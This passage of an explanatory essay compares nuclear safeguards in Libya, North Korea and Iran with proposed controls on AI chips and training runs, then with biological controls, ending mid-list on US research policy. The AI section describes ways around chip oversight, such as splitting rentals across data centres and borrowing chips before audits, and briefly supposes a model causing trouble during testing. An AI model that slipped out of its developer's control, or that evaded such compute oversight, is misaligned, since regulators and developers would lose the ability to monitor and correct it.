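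In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which agreed in December to give up its weapons programme. The IAEA had inspected Libya's declared research reactor for years without learning of the purchases. Intelligence agencies found the supply network. The Security Council responded in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control sensitive exports and punish private traffickers. This closed a legal gap, since selling centrifuge parts had not been a crime in some countries, but enforcement depends on customs officers and courts in almost 200 countries.

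### North Korea and the way out of the treaty

In North Korea, the accounting worked. The country joined the treaty in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992, when it declared that it had separated about 90 g of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors took samples and measured how much of the plutonium had decayed into americium, which builds up with age. The results pointed to several operations over several years. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites that probably held waste from the undeclared work, and a month later North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

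In June 1993 North Korea suspended its decision to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The next year, in a deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production under IAEA seals and cameras. The deal collapsed in late 2002 after American officials accused it of running a secret enrichment programme, which Khan's network had helped to supply. North Korea broke the seals, expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

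The treaty let North Korea build up its expertise as a member and then leave. Several governments have proposed requiring a departing state to return what it bought for peaceful use or keep it under inspection, but the treaty's members have never agreed to this.

### Iran and the missing uranium

Before June 2025, IAEA staff inspected Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On 12 June, the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspections and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw its staff.

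The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% when the bombing began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. That stock contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Iran also had 8,599.6 kg of uranium enriched to lower levels. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the agency believes that more than 200 kg of the 60% material remains at one site, but inspectors have not been able to check. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had kept uranium enriched to 20% and 60%.

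Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025 under an agreement signed in Cairo that September, but Iran cancelled it in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Iran gave inspectors no access between the June and September meetings of the Board, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). By the IAEA's report of 13 November, inspectors had been back only to Bushehr. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, wrote in that report that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge more than a year earlier and could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. The IAEA's goal is to detect diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month, and 17 months had passed.

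Libnanews (2026) rightly calls this gap a deficiency of international control, "not evidence of diversion" to a weapons programme. It will be hard to close. If some of the uranium lies under rubble, even an honest count could leave a MUF of many significant quantities. The IAEA also does not know where Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant is, because the bombing began on the day inspectors were due to see it, or how many centrifuges Iran has, because it has had no access to the workshops that make them since February 2021. Both matter because uranium at 60% needs so little further enrichment that a small hidden plant could bring it to weapons grade.

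Iran cites the war to justify refusing access. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, argues that safe access to bombed plants is "materially impossible" and that the IAEA itself suspended verification first, by withdrawing its inspectors for their safety. He cites Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which cover obligations that events have made impossible to perform and fundamental changes of circumstance. He adds that the agency has never reported the diversion of even "one gram" in Iran. Iranian officials also distrust the inspectors, and Iran says the $20 million the US State Department has offered for information about its nuclear work could tempt them to spy. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami,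 said on 29 November 2026 that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that a state cannot suspend safeguards under any circumstances. Speaking for the four in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) accepts that safety concerns have affected inspections. She adds that, according to the IAEA, no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors out and they could return at short notice. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the four governments repeated the point at the November meeting and accused Iran of "stonewalling".

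Iran's legal argument is reasonable for a wrecked plant in the middle of a war. It is much weaker for the 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks left undamaged, most of which Iran has also kept closed to inspectors. It is weaker still as a reason not to file reports. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* explains that the safeguards agreement requires a special report on nuclear material after events such as attacks or earthquakes. But Iran has a practical reason not to write that report. It would have to state where the uranium is, and two air forces that have already bombed the country twice would presumably find out. Safeguards depend on states believing that honest declarations will not make them easier to attack, and it is hard to see why Iran would believe that now. The United States is a poor advocate for the Western position because it is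 one of the attackers.

### Who acts on the warning

The IAEA can report a violation but cannot force a state to stop. Its statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board postponed this at five meetings, hoping Iran would cooperate. On 9 September 2026 it voted for referral by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) calls the referral, the first of Iran in 20 years, largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi urged Iran at a Council meeting on 27 October to grant inspectors immediate access, but Iran has not done so.

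The treaty's members have not agreed on a response either. Their 2026 review conference ended after four weeks without a consensus document, the third in a row to do so (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). American delegates insisted on wording that faulted Iran, according to diplomats cited in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran rejected this wording and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its plants.

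An agreement between governments could still bring the inspectors back. In June 2026 Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum that included plans to dilute Iran's enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, but Trump declared it over three weeks later.

Safeguards can alert governments to possible cheating and slow it down, because a state that cheats must either take material that inspectors count or build a whole supply chain in secret. North Korea made its false declaration in 1992 and tested its first bomb 14 years later. For eight of those years, its plutonium production was frozen under IAEA seals. In Iran, inspectors gave warnings for more than 20 years. Governments responded with sanctions, a 2015 agreement that capped enrichment at 3.67%, and eventually air strikes, after which the inspectors lost track of the uranium.

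## What nuclear control implies for AI chips and training runs

Inspectors can monitor nuclear weapons because every bomb needs material that is hard to make and easy to measure. Advanced chips are the only ingredient of AI that comes close. Governments can count them or refuse to export them, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Many proposals for AI oversight therefore give chips the role that fissile material has in nuclear control.

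### Chips, centrifuges and data centres

Sastry and colleagues compare the uranium and AI supply chains in an appendix. Mines and mills turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or bomb material. In AI, factories turn silicon into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model, which may or may not reach a dangerous level of ability. Both chains are slow and expensive, and outsiders could monitor them. They admit that the comparison is inexact, because the chips do the processing and data passes through them. A chip is closer to a centrifuge than to uranium, and a data centre is closer to an enrichment plant.

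Inspectors can weigh the uranium that an enrichment plant produces, but they can't do the same with the file that a training run produces. Control over chips still has some effect after training, though, because a developer needs chips every time someone uses the model, whereas a country that has built its bomb no longer needs the centrifuges.

Chip supply is also more concentrated than the supply of dual-use nuclear goods. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. Some steps in making advanced chips have only one manufacturer.

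### What a large training run takes

California's law on the largest AI models applies above 10^26 operations of training compute. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data and for each other, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed. In a day, one chip then performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations

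In 100 days, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so a developer needs about 29,000 chips to reach 10^26 in that time. With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw around 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes.

Nuclear analysts use a similar calculation to work out "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The table gives the equivalent for clusters of H100s.

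| Chips | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 13 months | 10.6 years |
| 3,000 | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| 29,000 | 10 days | 100 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

A data centre with 100,000 chips can pass California's threshold within a month, so an annual report would reach a regulator long after the run had ended. Newer chips shorten these times. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, is more than twice as fast, so fewer than 13,000 B200s can do the work of 29,000 H100s.

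### Registers, declarations and thresholds

A chip register would track AI chips much as nuclear accounts track uranium. Each advanced chip would have a serial number, and manufacturers, resellers and data centres would report every transfer. Sastry and colleagues suggest backing the register with tamper-proofing, inspections and satellite images. Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium in a reprocessing plant. Like the numbered fuel assemblies of a power reactor, they can be counted individually, which avoids the kind of measurement error found at Rokkasho.

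The register's weak point is chips that never enter it or disappear from it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is almost five times the 29,000 chips in the example, though the smuggled chips probably went to many different buyers.

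A developer could tell a government about a large training run before starting it, just as a state submits the design of a nuclear plant before it opens. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made companies report planned runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) propose that governments notify one another of large runs. Their precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies gave advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres.

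Two laws in force use a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher and does not require developers to give notice of a training run. Its requirements cover published safety plans, incident reports and, above all, the release of models. Neither law bans training runs, however large. The IAEA's 20% threshold for enriched uranium is similar, since crossing it brings more frequent inspections but does not by itself break the treaty.

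### Export controls and rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The system resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group, except that one government writes most of the rules and changes them often. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended the controls to the weights of some advanced closed models. The threshold for weights was 10^26 training operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS never enforced this framework and rescinded it in November 2026. Before rescinding it, BIS (2026) began considering licences case by case for sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. It had previously presumed it would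 refuse such licences.

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in other countries, which was the largest gap in the controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of American AI chips as new data centres there served Chinese customers. Nuclear power companies also routinely pay someone else's plant to enrich their own uranium. But the enriched uranium has to travel back in cylinders that inspectors can count, whereas a customer can download a trained model.

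BIS (2026) issued a rule against such rentals in mid-November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China or another restricted country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s.

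The limit is strict enough that a customer who stayed just under it would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. But it applies to each data centre, or to each group of data centres that share work, so a customer could rent 700 chips in each of 40 unconnected data centres. Training one model across them would be slow and would make them "linked" under the rule, but BIS would have to detect this. The rule therefore depends on data centres checking who ultimately owns their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

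The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise companies that its export rules did not cover selling computing time, and that it had asked Congress for a new law to cover such sales.

Ordinary smuggling remains a problem. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, diverted Nvidia chips to China. One response is to check where chips are. Under the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, the Commerce Department would require a way to detect the diversion of exported chips, such as audits or signals between each chip and a known server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the server receives a reply within 10 milliseconds of contacting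 a chip, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer.

The chip industry's trade association called such tracking "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who cosponsors the bill said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that it could be done (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). His account is plausible, because Nvidia announced at the end of November that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its own location software. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, along with a ban of at least 18 months on sales of Nvidia's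 stronger Blackwell chips to China.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March allows "periodic" audits as one way of complying, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, because a data centre that knows the date of an audit can borrow chips for the day. Nuclear inspectors value short notice and random samples for the same reason.

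### Where chips differ from uranium

Inspectors cannot tell from a chip what it will be used for, and the same model often has both harmless and harmful uses. Klyman and Piliero contrast this with the "hard lines" they see between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology. They exaggerate the contrast, since enriching uranium to the level of ordinary reactor fuel takes two-thirds of the work needed to make it weapons-grade. Still, an inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90% knows what to ask, while the size of a very large training run indicates only that someone is spending a lot of money, not what the model is for.

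The IAEA's 25 kg figure for uranium-235 is cautious, but it rests on the fact that a smaller mass, below some limit, will not explode. Compute has no such physical threshold. Lawmakers chose round numbers, such as 10^26 operations, near the compute used for the largest models of the time, and two models trained with the same compute can differ widely in what they can do. A limit could instead depend on the model itself. UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI suggested in November 2026 measuring progress with several tests, including perplexity, which shows how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. This would be closer to what regulators care about, but perplexity depends on which text the tester chooses, and a regulator could measure it only after part of the training was done.

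Hidden chips are also harder to find than hidden nuclear material. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, stress that plutonium and highly enriched uranium leave tiny traces with a measurable signature, while chips leave none. Sastry and colleagues accept that customs officers will find smuggled chips harder to detect. Big data centres are still easy to spot, so chip control does well on visibility as long as training takes place in them. It does well on concentration as long as a few companies make the chips, and on timing because it acts before anyone can use or steal the finished model.

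The most serious weakness of controlling chips and training runs is that people can bypass the controls. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of a 100-day run without 29,000 chips, and a developer who publishes the weights gives that result to everyone. Sastry and colleagues find no parallel in nuclear history, where knowing the design has rarely been enough to produce a bomb. A stolen model is more like a stolen warhead that the thief can copy for free. Distillation is a partial version of the same shortcut.

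Developers can also make up for less training by using more compute when the model answers questions. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2023 that developers could often cut training compute about tenfold by using ten to a hundred times more compute on each answer. Few companies with millions of customers could afford that on every question, but someone who wants a single computer virus easily could. This makes limits on training less effective and strengthens the case for monitoring chips while models are in use.

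Efficient training can keep a capable model below a computation threshold, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed. In late 2024 it reported training its V3 model on 2,048 chips in about two months, which comes to roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold. V3 was competitive on public tests with American models that had probably taken several times as much computation. The chips were H800s, a version that Nvidia had slowed down so that it could legally sell them to China under the 2022 rules. American officials extended the rules to cover H800s in 2023, after many of the chips had already arrived.

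### How fast a threshold loses its force

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute every year. Suppose that the first model with some dangerous skill takes 10^27 operations, and lawmakers set the threshold ten times lower to be safe. If the compute required for that skill falls by a factor r each year, the margin M lasts for

t = ln(M) / ln(r) years

With M = 10, t is 2.1 years if r = 3 and 1.3 years if r = 6. After t years, anyone can train a model with the dangerous skill without crossing the line.

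Nobody knows r precisely. The most widely cited estimate, published by Epoch AI researchers in 2024, is that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That puts r at about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. A tenfold margin would then last about 2.2 years, with a range of 1.4 to 3.9. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that r was about 4, which gives 1.7 years. The Epoch figure covers only pre-training, and later refinements add further gains for little extra compute, so r could be as high as 6. The estimates also assume that methods that work in very large runs work equally well in small ones, which is in some doubt. If they don't, a threshold lasts longer than the formula implies.

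A second measure is the lag between closed and open models. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average since 2023. This lag doesn't measure efficiency alone, because open developers also spend heavily on compute. But if a control covers a few leading companies and not those that publish weights, anyone may be able to download a model similar to the leaders' within months.

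Fixed thresholds become too broad as well as too narrow. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A regulator who spends equal effort on all of them wastes much of it on models that are no longer remarkable. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year, and the EU can change its figure without passing a new law. Raising the threshold as models grow would keep the paperwork manageable, but it would also exempt more of the models that match last year's best with less training compute. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls mostly determine when an ability spreads and to whom, and they say governments should use the delay to prepare defences.

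### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and some of his colleagues proposed in 2023 that an agency like the IAEA should oversee the most powerful AI. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, have pointed to the same model. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the agency that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, cite the control of nuclear weapons as a precedent. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* mentions a proposal from Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for an international agency and compulsory risk assessments before release.

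Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, who study military technology, reject the nuclear comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI is useful in almost every industry and has no input that a group of suppliers can deny to everyone else. AI's strategic value also grows gradually, they argue, while even one crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position. They call the nuclear regime an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. They expect Chinese companies to eventually make advanced chips, and they prefer standard-setting bodies like those for civil aviation and telecommunications.

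Kahn and Horowitz's strongest argument is that AI advances by degrees, which explains why AI has no equivalent of the "significant quantity" of nuclear material. They allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might bring a sudden change, but consider this unproven. Their argument that nuclear technology depends on scarce, geographically concentrated raw materials is weaker. Uranium ore is fairly common, and what most countries lack is the industry to enrich it, much as they lack the industry to make advanced chips. Enrichment technology also spread, through A. Q. Khan and others, yet export controls still delayed several weapons programmes. Kahn and Horowitz accept that export controls provide "a window of time". Sastry and colleagues claim little more than that, so the disagreement is mostly about how long the delay lasts and whether it justifies the controls.

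Afina and Lewis also objected in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that fear of one was distracting attention from harm already happening. The point about distraction is still persuasive, but the one about evidence is less convincing now that developers take the danger seriously enough to interrupt their own work. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most powerful models to focus on safety, according to UA.News.

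*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of nuclear technology, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Few propose copying the IAEA. Critics in the sample say that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that AI changes faster than institutions can, and that governments do not share a view of AI's dangers as they did of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz's main conclusion is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, shows which past mistakes to avoid and makes ambitious proposals respectable. This seems right, but Hatz selected works that use nuclear history to make recommendations, so the review cannot show how many specialists find the comparison useful.

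Hatz also describes a reply to the pessimists from Mauricio Baker, who compared AI with the verification of nuclear arms treaties in 2023. Baker argued that governments could reduce the problem to a size they have handled before if they count chips and develop the methods early. Treaties between nuclear rivals are a better precedent than the IAEA in one respect, because the agency mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. Most advanced computing is in the United States and China, so an agency for AI would have to begin by inspecting the strongest powers. Boudreaux, another author in the review, thinks the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers felt vulnerable and saw a common interest in stopping others. He doubts that Washington and Beijing have reached that point with AI, and export controls aimed at China do not make it easier to persuade Beijing.

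### Which risks this stage can reach

Loss of control is the danger that training-stage controls fit best. A model could cause trouble while its developer is still testing it, before any rule about release applies. If the developer has to declare a large run in advance, a regulator can ask how it will monitor the model and what would make it stop the run. Accidents of this kind are also likely to appear first in the most capable models, which for now come from the largest runs. The regulator doesn't have to catch an outsider either, because the developer is a known company that uses a lot of electricity.

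Compute control can delay misuse by outsiders. A criminal may have to wait longer for a model able to plan a serious cyberattack, and defenders can use the same models to repair software in the meantime. Compute control does less against narrow biological models, which can be dangerous even when trained with a small fraction of the compute. Biden's order therefore set their threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. About 2,900 H100s can perform that many in a day, and thousands of organisations could arrange that.

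Abuse of power by a model's owners is the hardest harm to prevent with these controls. A register would usefully show who holds the most chips, but a company can own all its chips legally, train a model under full inspection and then use it against the public. A government that licenses chips may itself abuse its power, and licensing would give it another means of control.

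## Why biological control fell on laboratories and lists of organisms

Nuclear accounting works because a kilogram of uranium stays a kilogram until someone moves it. Living things break this method because they multiply. *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that most biology laboratories grow, can divide about every half hour in warm broth. A culture that starts with N₀ cells and doubles every T hours contains, after t hours and until its food runs out,

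N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

One cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram. In 20 hours it can double forty times, producing about a trillion cells that together weigh a gram. A thief could therefore take a drop too small to show up on a scale or in the laboratory's accounts, and have as much as the laboratory a day or two later.

Many dangerous organisms also live in the wild. Anthrax bacteria survive in soil, plague circulates among rodents and ducks carry bird flu. Uranium also occurs naturally, but it has to go through an enrichment plant before it can be used in a bomb, whereas a germ in a sick animal is already infectious. Biology also can't have a threshold like the IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material. The IAEA can overlook a missing gram of plutonium because a bomb needs far more, but one person infected with a contagious virus can start an epidemic.

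The smallpox virus is the pathogen most like fissile material, because it no longer exists in nature. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, governments agreed to keep the remaining stocks in two laboratories, one American and one Russian. In July 2014, government staff clearing a storage room near Washington found six forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s, two of which still held live virus. Scientists can also now rebuild some viruses from synthetic DNA, so even a perfect count of vials would not be enough to control them.

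### A treaty without inspectors

The central rule of the Biological Weapons Convention restricts germs and toxins according to their purpose. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), members may not develop, produce or keep them unless the kind and amount suit a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to make a weapon. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. UNODA now counts 189 member states, but the treaty created no inspectorate.

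The Soviet Union soon showed the consequences of that omission. It had helped write the convention, yet it ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant but had no inspectors to send. The treaty lets members complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

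In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol, a supplementary treaty to help them check compliance. By July 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, had cut 343 pages of disputed wording to a 218-page compromise. Governments would declare certain facilities, and international staff would visit some of them. On 25 July Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the group that the United States would not accept the text "even with changes".

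The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) argued that the negotiators had wrongly modelled the protocol on the Chemical Weapons Convention. That convention works because the ingredients of poison gas come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. Inspectors can list and visit them all, and any unlisted plant is automatically suspicious. In biology, almost any sizeable facility could be turned to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they changed often. The protocol would have covered an almost random selection of them and sent visitors to a random sample of that selection, mostly in the countries least likely to cheat. Mahley also feared that visitors would learn trade secrets, such as a factory's capacity, and details of American defences against biological attack.

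Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, wrote that some fifty countries had been willing to finish the talks on the basis of Toth's text. India's ambassador said that day that he still hoped for a protocol (Sood 2001, *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood*). Canada and South Africa expressed regret, and Japan wondered how the group could go on without the Americans. Cuba accused Washington of holding the world hostage and said that American biodefence work worried it. The Acronym Institute reported that some diplomats suspected certain delegations of endorsing the text only to "score cheap points", because they expected the United States to kill it.

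Mahley was probably right that routine visits would seldom have caught a weapons programme, since a vaccine plant can change what it grows. He was less persuasive in rejecting any binding protocol, because supporters also wanted a legal way to investigate suspicious outbreaks, which other governments had lacked after Sverdlovsk. Defenders of the American decision reply that the talks were heading for deadlock anyway. Some delegations insisted that exporting countries give up their shared controls on germs and equipment, which the United States would never have accepted.

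That September *The New York Times* reported that the US government had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada to find out whether terrorists could do the same. The plant made harmless bacteria, and American officials called the project defensive research and therefore lawful. An inspector who found a similar plant elsewhere would have had to take its owner's word about its purpose. The convention's members took up verification again in 2022, when they set up a working group whose subjects also include compliance, according to EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*.

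### Asilomar and the conditions on a grant

Scientists had meanwhile developed a different kind of control over work in their own laboratories. In 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume. They agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk, and not to do the most dangerous ones for the time being.

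The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this advice into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines are a condition of NIH grants. Each institution must have a biosafety committee review its work and must report significant accidents within 30 days, or immediately if they expose staff to the more dangerous organisms. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy on all biohazards. According to NIH's comparison of the two (2026), the new policy would cover natural germs as well as engineered ones, but still only at institutions that NIH supports.

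The 1974 pause held partly because few laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on the same funders, and nobody yet had a product to sell. The meeting left deliberate misuse off its agenda, so the resulting rules dealt with accidents by well-meaning people. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, went further than the federal government in 1977, when its city council made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, including those of private companies. The biotechnology industry grew up there anyway, which is some evidence that a rule for everyone need not drive research away.

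### The four biosafety levels

Since 1984 the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, have published a manual that sorts laboratories into four biosafety levels. Each level includes the precautions of the level below. The last column of the table shows how many institutions had approval in 2024 to work at each level with the organisms and toxins that the government lists as most dangerous. Some institutions have laboratories at several levels.

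| Level | Typical organism | What it adds | Institutions, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Hand-washing, no food or drink, safe waste disposal | None |
| 2 | Salmonella | Trained staff, limited access, ventilated cabinets for work that makes droplets | 65 |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Double doors, air that flows inwards, all open work in cabinets | 181 |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, a shower on leaving, a separate air supply | 8 |

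Biosafety levels are easy to inspect because they mostly concern rooms, equipment and training. An inspector can measure which way the air flows, for example. But the choice of level depends on what is already known about the organism. If an experiment might produce something more dangerous than its starting material, the laboratory has to choose the level before anyone can test the result.

### The Select Agent Program

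In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. This broke hardly any law. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring controls on shipments of listed organisms and toxins, called "select agents", but a laboratory that already had them could keep them without telling anyone. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people. New laws in 2001 and 2002 barred certain people from access to select agents and made every holder register.

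An institution that wants to hold a select agent today must tell the government which one, who will handle it, where and why. Inspectors visit the institution before approving it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) checks each person's records, and the check is valid for three years. Transfers between institutions need advance permission, and holders must immediately report any theft, loss or release.

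The 2024 annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program, its latest, gives these figures:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered institutions | 230 |
| People approved for access | 8,902 |
| People barred after a records check | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Thefts / losses / releases reported | 0 / 9 / 273 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

A "release" includes any exposure of a worker, so 273 of them is less alarming than it sounds, and none made anyone ill. A programme that received no reports would be more worrying. A "loss" means a holder cannot account for something, and the FBI investigates each one. The cause can be ordinary. In an older case that the CDC described to Congress, the FBI traced a missing shipment to Belgium, where it had already been incinerated. Counting vials is still useful because it shows when one is missing, but nobody can count the copies a worker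 might grow and take home.

According to the programme, its work has led to no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003 and no illness among the public, but that claim holds only for listed organisms. In 2009 a Chicago researcher died after catching plague from a weakened laboratory strain that the rules did not cover because experts had judged it safe. The 2024 list included the original SARS virus and laboratory hybrids of it with the virus that causes COVID-19, but not the COVID-19 virus itself. A list of organisms is also little help in judging who can be trusted with them. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an army scientist authorised to work in the laboratory, though he died before the evidence could be tested at trial. A records check is much better at excluding a man like Harris than a scientist with authorised access.

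Legis1 (2026), a legislative news service, reports that the Congressional Research Service found that no other federal law enforces biosafety nationwide. For anything not on the list, the government relies mainly on its power to withhold funding.

### From a list of organisms to a list of outcomes

In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, reported that they had made bird flu able to spread between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Supporters said the work would help to spot a dangerous strain early, while critics said it had created one. A 2012 US policy required extra review of seven kinds of experiment, but only with 15 listed agents. After a series of laboratory accidents, the US government stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014. It resumed funding in 2017 with a new review, and tightened the rules again in 2024.

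In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for such research and gave officials 120 days to write a stricter policy. It came out almost eleven months late, on 28 July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, drops the list of organisms and names seven outcomes:

1. making an organism or toxin more harmful
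2. weakening immunity or vaccines against it
3. helping it to resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it hardier or more able to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
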